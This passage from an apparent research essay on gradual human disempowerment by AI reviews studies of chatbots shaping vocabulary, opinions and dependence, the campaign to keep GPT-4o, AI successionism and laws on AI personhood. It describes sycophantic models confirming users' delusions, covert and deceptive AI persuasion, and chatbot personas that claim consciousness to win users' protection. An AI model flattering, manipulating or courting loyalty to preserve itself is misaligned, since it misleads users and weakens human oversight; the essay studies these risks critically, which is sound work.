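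Quebec's elite schools prepared students for the old professions, and 69% of those who graduated between 1939 and 1950 became priests, doctors or lawyers. The institutions that kept people French therefore probably also helped to keep business under English control. French speakers kept their language through the recovery but gave up much of the religion that had protected it, mostly by choice. Church attendance collapsed after 1960, and the birth rate roughly halved between the late 1950s and the early 1970s.

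### East Germans and the welfare state

East Germany's government fell in 1989, and the country joined West Germany in October 1990. East Germans kept some of the political views they had formed under communism, although most had been watching West German television for years. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used surveys from 1997 and 2002 to compare East and West Germans. The surveys asked whether the state, private forces or some mixture of the two should provide financial security for families, the old, the sick, the unemployed and people who need care.

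East Germans were much more likely to choose the state than West Germans of similar income, age, education and occupation. Older East Germans, who had lived longest under communism, differed most from West Germans of their age. Self-interest explained some of the difference, because the East was poorer and gained from redistribution. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), a summary of an earlier draft, estimates this share at about a third. East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out, a central idea of Marxism.

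The difference shrank between 1997 and 2002. At that rate, it would have almost disappeared in 20 to 40 years, or one to two generations. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that about one-third of the convergence came from older people dying and younger ones growing up, and two-thirds from individuals changing their minds. Convergence would have been slower if people kept the values they acquired in childhood for life.

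But the convergence slowed down, as later researchers found when they added the 2017 round of the same survey. In 1997, East Germans had been 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to choose the state. On care for the sick, they were still about 10 points more likely in 2017, and that gap had closed by only 1.5 points in fifteen years. At that rate, it would take another 98 years to disappear. Attitudes to support for the unemployed converged much faster. On the other questions, the change after 2002 was too small to distinguish from chance, and most of the remaining convergence came from one generation replacing another. People who were going to change their minds had apparently done so within about a decade.

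Some of the difference has passed to people who never lived under communism. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with at least one East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families, and probably old people as well. Being born in the East made no clear difference after accounting for where their parents came from. The sample had fewer than 900 people, and on the other three questions the effect of having an East German parent could be due to chance. The results still suggest that some families passed on attitudes that schools and media no longer promoted.

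Communism may not account for all of this. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the two regions already differed before the Second World War and that about a fifth of the East's population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. People who disliked a large state may have been more likely to leave. Such selective migration would not easily explain why the difference grew with the number of years people had spent under communism, or why individuals changed their views after 1990.

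The other reason is that East Germans did not regain economic power as completely as they gained the vote. According to Economics Observatory's *Germany's reunification*, economic integration takes generations, and too little local ownership has held the East back. East Germans' insecurity during reunification still makes them less satisfied with democracy. When the follow-up researchers allowed for regional unemployment, the estimated difference in 1997 fell by roughly a quarter to a third. So some of the apparent cultural lag may be a response to a material gap that still exists.

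East Germany is evidence that attitudes can persist, but these attitudes need not be a loss. Wanting the state to look after the sick is a reasonable political view, and West Germans moved towards it between 1997 and 2017. The evidence is more useful for estimating how long a government's influence on people's preferences can outlast the government itself. A good part of that influence seems to last longer than one generation, even in a country with free media, fair elections and large transfers of money.

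### American wealth and American culture

Culture also lags when a country gains power. By the estimates economic historians use most often, the American economy became larger than Britain's in the 1870s, and American income per person passed Britain's around 1900. American culture did not lead the world at either date. Well-off Americans still bought European paintings, and ambitious American scientists commonly went to Germany to study.

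Until 1891 the United States did not protect most foreign authors' copyright, so American publishers could print Charles Dickens without paying him, while they had to pay American novelists. British books were therefore cheaper, and Americans read a great deal of British fiction even though their country was richer. Davidson expects wealthy customers to control the culture they pay for, but for decades American readers bought what was cheap and good, despite complaints from American writers.

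The delay varied by medium. In film there was hardly any older tradition to displace, and the First World War cut European studios off from money, staff and markets. By the mid-1920s, American films filled most of the screen time in British cinemas, about fifty years after the American economy had overtaken Britain's. In painting, New York did not replace Paris as the leading centre until after the Second World War. By then, refugees from Hitler had also strengthened American universities. Wealth made these changes possible, but wars in Europe strongly affected their timing.

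Britain tried to limit the dominance of American films with a 1927 act that required cinemas to show a minimum share of British films. American companies responded partly by paying for cheap British films that met the requirement but that few people wanted to see. British culture nevertheless kept a large foreign audience long after Britain had lost its economic lead, as the Beatles' success in the United States in 1964 showed. Like the Greek teachers in Rome, British musicians and writers influenced a richer and stronger country, but this did not restore Britain's former power.

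France after the Second World War shows how material weakness can directly open a country's culture to foreign influence. In May 1946 Léon Blum, a former prime minister, and James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, signed agreements that cancelled most of France's war debt and provided new credit. The agreements also replaced France's prewar limit on the number of foreign films it let in with a rule that cinemas had to show French films for four weeks in every thirteen, leaving the other nine open to Hollywood. American studios also had several years of films that the German occupation had kept out of France.

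French film workers protested, and in 1948 the French and American governments changed the terms of their film agreement. French cinemas had to show French films for five weeks in every thirteen, and American studios could release no more than 121 dubbed films a year there. The French parliament also introduced a tax on cinema tickets to help pay for French films, and French governments have supported the industry ever since. Historians disagree about how hard the American government pressed for the original terms. French negotiators may have cared more about coal and wheat than about cinema, and many cinema owners and filmgoers wanted the American films.

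On either account, France, which needed credit, gave up some control over its cinema screens and regained part of it a little over two years later. It recovered much faster than Ireland. It still had directors, actors and an audience used to French films, and it acted before a generation had grown up without them.

### Losing ground slowly

These delays make comparisons at a single date misleading. An observer in 1900 who compared American industry with the books Americans read might have concluded that culture does not depend on wealth, but fifty years later the same observer would probably have concluded the opposite. A mismatch between a people's wealth and its cultural influence is therefore weak evidence that the two are independent, because one may not have caught up with the other. Likewise, if people kept a lively culture for twenty years after losing most of their economic power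 to AI, that would not show that the culture was safe.

Because culture changes more slowly than wealth and political power, people have time to act before it is lost, but some act later than others. French speakers in Quebec took control of the economy's main institutions while four-fifths of the province still spoke French. The Irish won their state when fewer than one in five people in its territory could speak Irish. A society that planned to deal with jobs and incomes before culture would risk a similar loss, since it might regain its wealth only after the people who could have passed on the old culture had died.

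It was mostly parents, neighbours, teachers and priests who kept these cultures going, and they did not need the richer group's permission to talk to their children. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the work of making culture and passing it on. A family that lost its wages but still raised its own children might keep its language and values for decades, as Irish families did. That period would probably be much shorter if the children already did most of their learning and talking with AI systems that somebody else controlled.

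## What AI has done to culture while people still hold money and office

Chatbots now have some of the conversations through which parents, teachers and priests passed on culture, while people still own nearly all wealth and hold every public office. If people can begin to lose control of their culture before they lose their money and votes, signs of this could already be visible.

The test is only partial, because relative economic disempowerment may already have begun. AI companies' income has grown much faster than most households'. Most studies have also followed people for only minutes or weeks, and they mainly measure influence, meaning a change in what people say or think. It is more worrying if people come to depend on an AI and would struggle without it, and worse still if they lose control and can't undo a change they dislike.

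### Words that people pick up from chatbots

Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" far more often than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tested whether people then started saying it more often. They analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted conversation from English-language podcasts, because someone reading from a script might be reading out ChatGPT's words. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

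Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than expected. The rise was a little over 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a sample of all categories, while use in sports podcasts fell slightly. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) compared 34 such words in podcasts from before and after 2022. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of how language affects thought, an analysis of 22 million words of unscripted podcast speech found the same convergence with ChatGPT's vocabulary.

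Yakura and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

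That fits Sahoo's claim that cultural loss hides itself, but the later history of "delve" does not. Its use began to fall in mid-2024, and by early 2026 it was about 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below across all podcast categories. By then many people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than before, perhaps because fewer people associate them with AI.

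The chatbots' vocabulary seems to come from a stage of training in which developers adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly. Nobody appears to have wanted the public to say "delve", and it is hard to see who gained from it. This is therefore influence rather than disempowerment, and speakers could easily reverse it. The spread of words also doesn't show whether values spread in the same way, because someone who changes their mind about the death penalty may have to argue with their family, while switching from "cup" to "mug" involves no sacrifice. But Yakura and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people now talk to a few companies' models, so anything that did spread this way would come from very few sources.

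### Writing with an assistant

AI can also affect people's opinions while they write. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions. These included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An AI assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side offered to finish people's sentences. In a survey afterwards, those who had used it gave views closer to its side, and most had not noticed its bias.

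Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that people's opinions shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale. It also reports that opinions shifted even if people didn't accept the suggested text, and that warning them about the bias made little difference. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why rejecting a suggestion may not prevent the shift. Writers with an AI assistant stop searching their memories for something to say and start judging and developing what the assistant offers, so they can reject every sentence and still have spent the time thinking about its points.

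A company that chose its assistant's leanings could sway users' opinions without most of them realising. The experiments don't show that any company does this, and a survey taken just after the task can't show whether the new opinions last.

Assistants can also narrow the range of what people express without anyone intending it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then wrote another version for each writer, who could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Other readers judged both versions without knowing which was which. The main study had 1,501 writers and about 10,000 readers.

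The AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and 4.5 points more politically extreme. Writers also seemed more optimistic and less angry, and readers were much more likely to take them for educated people with high incomes. The AI versions varied less than the human ones on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers rated. Much of this narrowing came from writers who had seemed unsure of themselves. Those near the bottom in confidence gained 18 points with AI, while those near the top gained fewer than 3. Models from three companies changed the text in much the same direction.

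Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme than they were, yet they preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and about half of those who did so said it expressed their opinion better. They had already written a paragraph of their own, so choosing the AI version saved them no effort. To test whether writers were unaware of the problem, Röttger and colleagues warned another group about what AI tends to do to political opinions. The warning changed neither how often people edited the AI text nor how often they chose it.

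No individual writer lost control, because the alternative was already on the screen. But if most people choose the AI version, the public will seem more certain and more uniform to readers than it is, which hardly anybody asked for. Companies also have a reason not to correct this. When the researchers used a model trained on readers' ratings to pick versions closer to the writer's own stance, the text became less extreme but writers accepted it less often. A company that made this change alone would risk losing users, as owners in the clickbait market would.

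Other AI users gain most directly. In a further study, 8,798 readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and the more the AI text distorted a writer's views, the more it persuaded them. People who write without AI may then find it harder to be heard, which pressures them to use it even if they would prefer not to. Many people already write with it. The review of language research cites an estimate that AI processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in a large medical database in 2024. But the political paragraphs came from paid volunteers, so the experiment can't show how far real debate has narrowed.

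### Arguing against champions

Researchers have also measured what happens when an AI tries to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first study, British adults rated their agreement with a policy, exchanged messages about it with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

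The human persuaders included the best performers from a three-week persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, were paid to research them and could win prizes of up to £1,000. A later study added professional canvassers.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in percentage points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
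| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won mainly by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and it mattered little whether the claims were true. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and they felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims.

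In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could both raise and lower belief. Instructing them to use only accurate information greatly reduced their success in promoting conspiracies, and one recent model almost entirely refused to promote them. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. The public's protection therefore depended largely on the developers, and much less on people's own ability to spot falsehoods.

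The AI also persuaded people to donate more money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate part of it to Save the Children. People who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had discussed something else. Talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 7 pence over the same baseline.

Commercial sellers could use the same ability. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, after secretly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose the sponsored books nearly three times as often when a chatbot promoted them as when they used ordinary search. These shoppers still hold their own money, but the company that runs the chatbot has more say over where it goes.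 That weakens Davidson's argument that rich customers will control what they are sold, though a book is a small purchase and buyers can learn from a bad one.

In these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people. Ordinary advice may have much less effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with a final sample of 572 people. Researchers entered them in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither changed how much they chose to give.

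The effects of persuasion also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on their political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people made a new decision about donating some months after the first, the earlier conversation made no measurable difference.

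All this shows considerable influence, but not dependence or loss of control, since people agreed to a conversation and could weigh the reasons they heard. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The finding that people can't tell true claims from false ones makes this distinction harder to apply in practice. The gains would go to whoever can run the best models, or to the companies that decide what those models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer rivals.

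### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Gradual disempowerment would be slower and less open than a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used an ordinary chatbot. The second used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

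Eight weeks of hidden argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those are changes of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The largest effects come from conversations in which people can see that the AI is arguing with them and can leave. Influence that people didn't notice was about a tenth as strong, apparently partly because people rarely bring up economic policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate.

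A small effect could still matter if it kept growing. Suppose that each eight weeks of hidden argument adds 0.034. Whether this ever becomes large depends on how quickly the earlier influence wears off. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about a seventh of the AI's effect was left after ten months. If influence fades at a steady rate, this means that about 70% is left after eight weeks. The total then approaches a ceiling of

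0.034 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.11

| Time with the hidden persuader | Shift if nothing fades | Shift if 30% fades every eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| One year | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Two years | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Five years | 1.1 | 0.11 |

If its effect didn't fade, hidden argument would overtake the single open conversation in less than two years, but with fading it would never reach a third of that conversation's effect, and its own effect would wear off once the argument stopped. The ceiling of 0.11 is about the size of the smaller effects of China's politics textbook, which the government thought worth the effort. The rate of fading used here comes from a different experiment with single conversations, and steady repetition may change views more lastingly than one debate does.

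The experiment also leaves out much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. It tested a subject on which people already had an opinion and kept hearing about from friends and the news. Someone's idea of what a good friend is like may get less outside correction, especially if they form it while talking to an AI companion. Participants also lived among people who did not have the covertly persuasive chatbot. If everyone's chatbot leaned the same way, friends and colleagues would repeat its view. Because the comparison group used an ordinary chatbot, the study measured the effect of the added persuasion, not any drift that ordinary chatbots already cause.

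In the autocomplete study, by contrast, a bias that most people missed produced a sizeable shift in one sitting. The two findings are compatible if influence is limited mainly by whether people are paying attention to the subject. Someone writing a paragraph about the death penalty is already thinking about it, so the assistant's influence doesn't depend on the subject coming up. Hidden influence may be strongest in tasks where people bring the question and the AI writes the first draft of an answer.

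Better information helps people resist deliberate persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested notices shown before conversations about 60 British policy issues on which AI had been especially persuasive. A simple label did little, but a card that disclosed the chatbot's aim and showed its actual instructions made it less persuasive. This remedy only works when someone has an aim to disclose, and nobody was trying to change people's vocabulary when they picked up "delve" from ChatGPT.

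In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli finds no evidence of AI persuasion outside the laboratory. He argues that we would expect to see results by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use AI models. This is a fair challenge to forecasts of mass manipulation. It is weaker evidence against slow drift, because researchers would struggle to separate a one-point change in opinion from the effects of everything else that happens in a year.

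### Asking a chatbot what to think

*Who's in Charge?* looked at what people do with chatbots of their own accord, whereas the experiments put them in situations that researchers had designed. Researchers from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two of Kulveit's co-authors used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values.

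Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. When moderate cases are included, the rate was highest for personal questions that people used to take to friends, relatives and priests. It was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about society and culture or about health, and below 1% in those about software development.

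Claude seldom pushed people into this. They usually asked for a verdict, such as whether a partner was manipulative, and accepted it. False beliefs arose mostly when Claude agreed with suspicions users brought to the conversation, and much less often when it invented something. Some people asked for word-for-word messages to send to a partner and came back for more.

Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In about 0.018% of conversations, people had acted on Claude's guidance in a way that seemed to conflict with their values. Many had sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 0.048%, people had adopted a false belief and acted on it, such as by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret.

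This difference helps with Sahoo's claim. People noticed when a message didn't sound like them because they still knew how they wanted to speak, but people whose beliefs had changed had lost the standard by which they might have noticed. The method could find a case only if the person gave some sign of it in the same conversation, so the true rates are probably higher.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm. Companies often use such approval to train their models. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes chose the more disempowering answer. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could be because different people had started leaving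 ratings.

A company that follows its customers' approval may make its product worse for them, as in Davidson's story of ever more flattering AIs, while gaining satisfied users, at least for a time. A minority of users show dependence, including some who asked the AI whether to shower or eat first and feared losing access to it. But the study examined conversations one at a time and didn't compare users with people who took the same questions to a friend, who might also have told them that their partner was in the wrong. It can't show that Claude caused the dependence or that a whole society's judgement had changed.

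### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, its previous main model, from ChatGPT. Many users had liked GPT-4o's warm, flattering manner, and some thought of it as a friend or partner. Most of the mystical "Spiral Personas" had also appeared in GPT-4o. Users protested on Reddit and X, many of them under the tag #keep4o, and described the change as a bereavement.

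OpenAI gave in within about a day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that subscribers would get GPT-4o back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future removal. He also wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technologies. The company made GPT-5 warmer as well. Over the following months, several families sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives' delusions or suicides. OpenAI contested the claims.

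OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. In late January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users campaigned again, but the company went ahead. The 0.1% figure understates the model's popularity, because only paying customers could choose it, and even that share of ChatGPT's users was hundreds of thousands of people.

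The August campaign can be read as a small instance of culture protecting an AI before AIs had any material power. GPT-4o had no money or legal rights, but people defended it. As far as anyone knows, it had not planned this. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval, which produced a manner that people grew fond of, and that fondness gave them a reason to defend it. Selection could favour personas that win this sort of loyalty, just as it favours catchy songs.

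But GPT-4o's defenders had influence because of their own economic power. OpenAI gave the model back to subscribers, who paid at least $20 a month, but not to free users. Unhappy subscribers could move to competitors. OpenAI later retired the model despite its users' loyalty, when few customers chose it and lawsuits had made it costly to keep. Both decisions make sense for a company weighing revenue against risk, which supports Davidson's view that paying customers and human owners stay in charge.

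Some users clearly depended on GPT-4o. If anyone lost control, it was these users, who lost it to OpenAI, which could remove a companion overnight. It is harder to say whether they also lost control to the model. To apply the test from *Sour Grapes*, we would need to know whether they returned to human company once GPT-4o was gone or found another AI, and we can't tell that from the campaign.

The episode is also a poor guide to what would happen with a far more popular companion. OpenAI could disappoint one user in a thousand, but if a third of subscribers were ready to leave over a change of personality, the company might keep a model it believed was harming them. Customers' spending would then discourage the company from correcting the product.

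## How cultural influence could turn into loss of wealth and political power

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o spent money and effort on it, but their subscriptions went to OpenAI, and the model itself gained nothing. A cultural change turns into a loss of wealth and political power only when people give up property, votes or control over decisions. Order, the claim that cultural loss can cause material loss, depends on this conversion. It also matters for sufficiency, the claim that cultural loss can be grave by itself. If people who lost their culture soon handed over their money and votes too, no society would stay for long in a state of cultural loss alone.

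Davidson first took Kulveit and colleagues to be describing a sequence that begins with economic loss. Kulveit's co-author David Krueger told him that culture and the economy could fail together. Krueger also wrote, in a reply under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that the version he finds most concerning begins when people come to believe they should hand over as much power to AI as they can, as quickly as they can. Davidson accepts that culture may shift in this way without any earlier economic loss.

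### Giving wealth away

The most direct route is for people to give their property to AIs, or leave it to them in their wills. If only a fixed group of people does this, the loss is limited. Suppose that AIs could own property, that people who hold 20% of all wealth give AIs 5% of what they have each year, and that everyone's wealth grows at the same rate. After 30 years the givers have 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of their original share left, which is 4.3% of all wealth. With everyone else's 80%, people still hold about 84%. However long the giving goes on, people's total share stays above 80%, because nobody joins the givers and they can't give away more than their original 20%.

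That floor disappears if the idea spreads. In the table below, the owners of some part of the remaining wealth adopt the idea each year and start giving away 5% a year themselves.

| Part of the non-givers' wealth whose owners join each year | People's share after 30 years | People's share after 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 81% |
| 2% | 66% | 38% |
| 5% | 49% | 16% |

The example assumes that believers give a lot. If a household's wealth is five times its income, giving away 5% of its wealth each year takes a quarter of its income, far more than most religions ask for. But the danger depends much more on how many other people start giving than on how much the first believers give. Even if the first believers handed over everything on the first day, people would still hold 80% of the wealth.

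Wills may matter more than gifts, because dying people give up nothing they could still use. If each generation left a tenth of its wealth to AIs, people would hold about 59% after five generations. Some countries limit this by law. French parents must leave at least half of their estate to an only child, and more if they have several children, but parents in most American states can disinherit their adult children.

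### Why successionism might spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit tries to explain why people might take up such an idea. He believes successionism is false and dangerous, but sets aside the question of whether it is true. He argues that ideas often spread because they relieve a tension between things people already believe.

AI developers feel this tension most strongly. Most of them know the argument that people would probably lose control of minds much more powerful than their own, yet they keep building such minds and want to think of themselves as good. Other people may grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, or want to be on the winning side. Many have also learned to expect new technology to make life better. Believing that the replacement of humanity is noble or inevitable eases all these tensions at once and lets developers see themselves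 as heroes. Developers can also tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, and Kulveit thinks these beliefs are more common than successionism.

Kulveit expects successionism to grow by recombining ideas that are already popular. Some people dwell on human cruelty and irrationality, which makes the end of humanity seem less sad. Others extend arguments against racism and cruelty to animals to cover AIs, so that favouring humans looks like prejudice. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", which suggests that they should inherit from us. Three AI entrepreneurs, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, have written that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it.

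AI systems can spread these ideas too. Unmoderated chatbot personas do well if they claim to be conscious and make users want to protect them, while companies want assistants that seem harmless and content to serve. Kulveit thinks these opposing pressures produce a softer message, in which AIs talk about partnership and their own moral status but seldom about replacing anyone.

He argues that successionism could spread, but he doesn't count how many people believe it. Relief from tension could also explain the opposite belief, since it can be comforting to think that humans will always be in charge. Some people may come to successionism through careful thought. For example, Davidson says that succession would be good if the AIs were well aligned, meaning that they reliably pursued what people value.

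Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to the development of advanced AI, which suggests they would be converted first. They are few, but some of them are extremely rich and make decisions that affect everyone else. Elon Musk says that the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" in an argument about AI in 2015. The table above measures wealth rather than numbers of people, so successionism could be a fringe belief in opinion polls and still have a large effect on who owns what.

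Kulveit hopes that people who know about this pressure will be more suspicious of beliefs that make them heroes. He also wants stronger arguments for humanity, because he thinks denying AI's abilities, or flatly denying that AIs could have moral status, will not hold up. One commenter turned his arguments into slogans such as "You can't take AI replacement back". Another warned that slogans can polarise people and that AI may be better at producing slogans than at maintaining humane institutions.

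### What AIs may own

At least in the United States, an AI can't currently own what a successionist might want to give it. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), American law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, who can hold rights and duties. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have gone further and banned AI personhood, and lawmakers in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

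The newer bills deal directly with cultural influence turning into wealth and political power. Ohio's would stop AI systems from owning property, leading a business or marrying (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). In Kentucky, a Democratic representative has proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

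These laws have little immediate effect, since AIs already had no rights. They mainly stop judges from granting AIs personhood in the future. They are imperfect evidence of public resistance to AI, because Idaho's law, the first of them, passed before ChatGPT existed, and its supporters were mostly worried about rights for animals and the environment.

Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, is considering a new kind of company run by an AI agent. At the agent's direction, the company could hold and sell property, take on debts and go to court in its own name, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. It would have a single human or corporate member, so the AI would run the company without owning it, according to The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*. The draft bill, the Delaware General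 Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would first test these companies in a supervised programme and needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber to pass. It was still a proposal in November, when Quinn (2026) described it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

Delaware's secretary of state and the head of Norm Ai, a company that worked on the draft, argued for the bill in Fortune (2026), saying that AI agents will do business regardless of the law and that a legal identity would give courts a clear target for damages. In October, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

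Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that almost any right for AIs, including the right to run companies without humans, starts a slippery slope towards human disempowerment. They want humans to keep control of AI systems, and they want courts to be able to see how those systems reached their decisions. AI Frontiers leaves open whether rights would help or harm humans. An AI that could own money and computing power could also lose them in court, which might give it a reason to obey the law. However, it could also accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense, though a powerful enough AI might manage that without any legal status.

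Bans on AI personhood close only the most direct route. They don't address whether a company, which is already a legal person, may leave all its decisions to an AI, or stop a believer from founding an ordinary company, staffing it with AIs and telling them to spend its money as they see fit. People already provide for pets, which can't own anything either, by leaving money to a trustee. Davidson would want a human to ultimately own any company that AIs run, unless there were strong evidence that the AIs were deeply aligned, but that protects people only if the owner is willing to overrule the AI.

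### Voting and deferring

Successionists could do more damage by voting than by giving away their wealth. A successionist majority that owned only 20% of the wealth could still vote to let AIs own property, or to stop taxing what AIs earn. Davidson relies on those taxes and thinks people could easily set them above 50%, but voters who believed that AIs deserve what they earn would have no reason to tax them that heavily.

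Giving AIs the vote would be harder to undo. AI Frontiers points out that a single firm could create very large numbers of voters by copying its AI system. People who regretted the change might then be unable to win the election that would reverse it. A narrow legal right to sign contracts would not have this effect.

In a 2023 national survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, only 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AIs, while 69% supported a ban on creating sentient AI. The question about rights asked people to suppose that the AI is sentient, so support for rights could grow without any change in people's values if more of them came to believe that the chatbots they talk to have feelings. Personas that claim to be conscious would benefit from that belief, and people may have no way to check it.

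People can also keep their property and votes but stop using them. In his attempt at the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, Davidson imagines people who think it is fine for AIs to use part of the economy for whatever they like. One of them might say, "If an AI wants to make paperclips, who am I to judge?" These people would still be the legal owners, so measured human wealth would not fall.

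Krueger describes a more calculating version, in which a business owner might accept a deal that makes him rich and powerful for the next hundred years, after which his AI takes over his domain and does as it pleases. Others who care more about the distant future would then face rivals with more resources today, and might have to take similar deals to stay in business. Davidson sees how this could happen, and gives the example of groups that would accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe in exchange for higher status over the next twenty years. But he expects people with long, comfortable lives ahead of them to become more cautious.

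Deferring to AI is not always a loss. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep control from AIs that are wiser and better motivated than people, and compares human oversight of such AIs to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. An investor who lets an AI manage her savings has lost nothing if she can read its reports, change its instructions and take her money back. A society that defers to AI on most decisions needs the same abilities, which are harder to keep once nobody remembers how to run things without AI.

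### When a loss spreads

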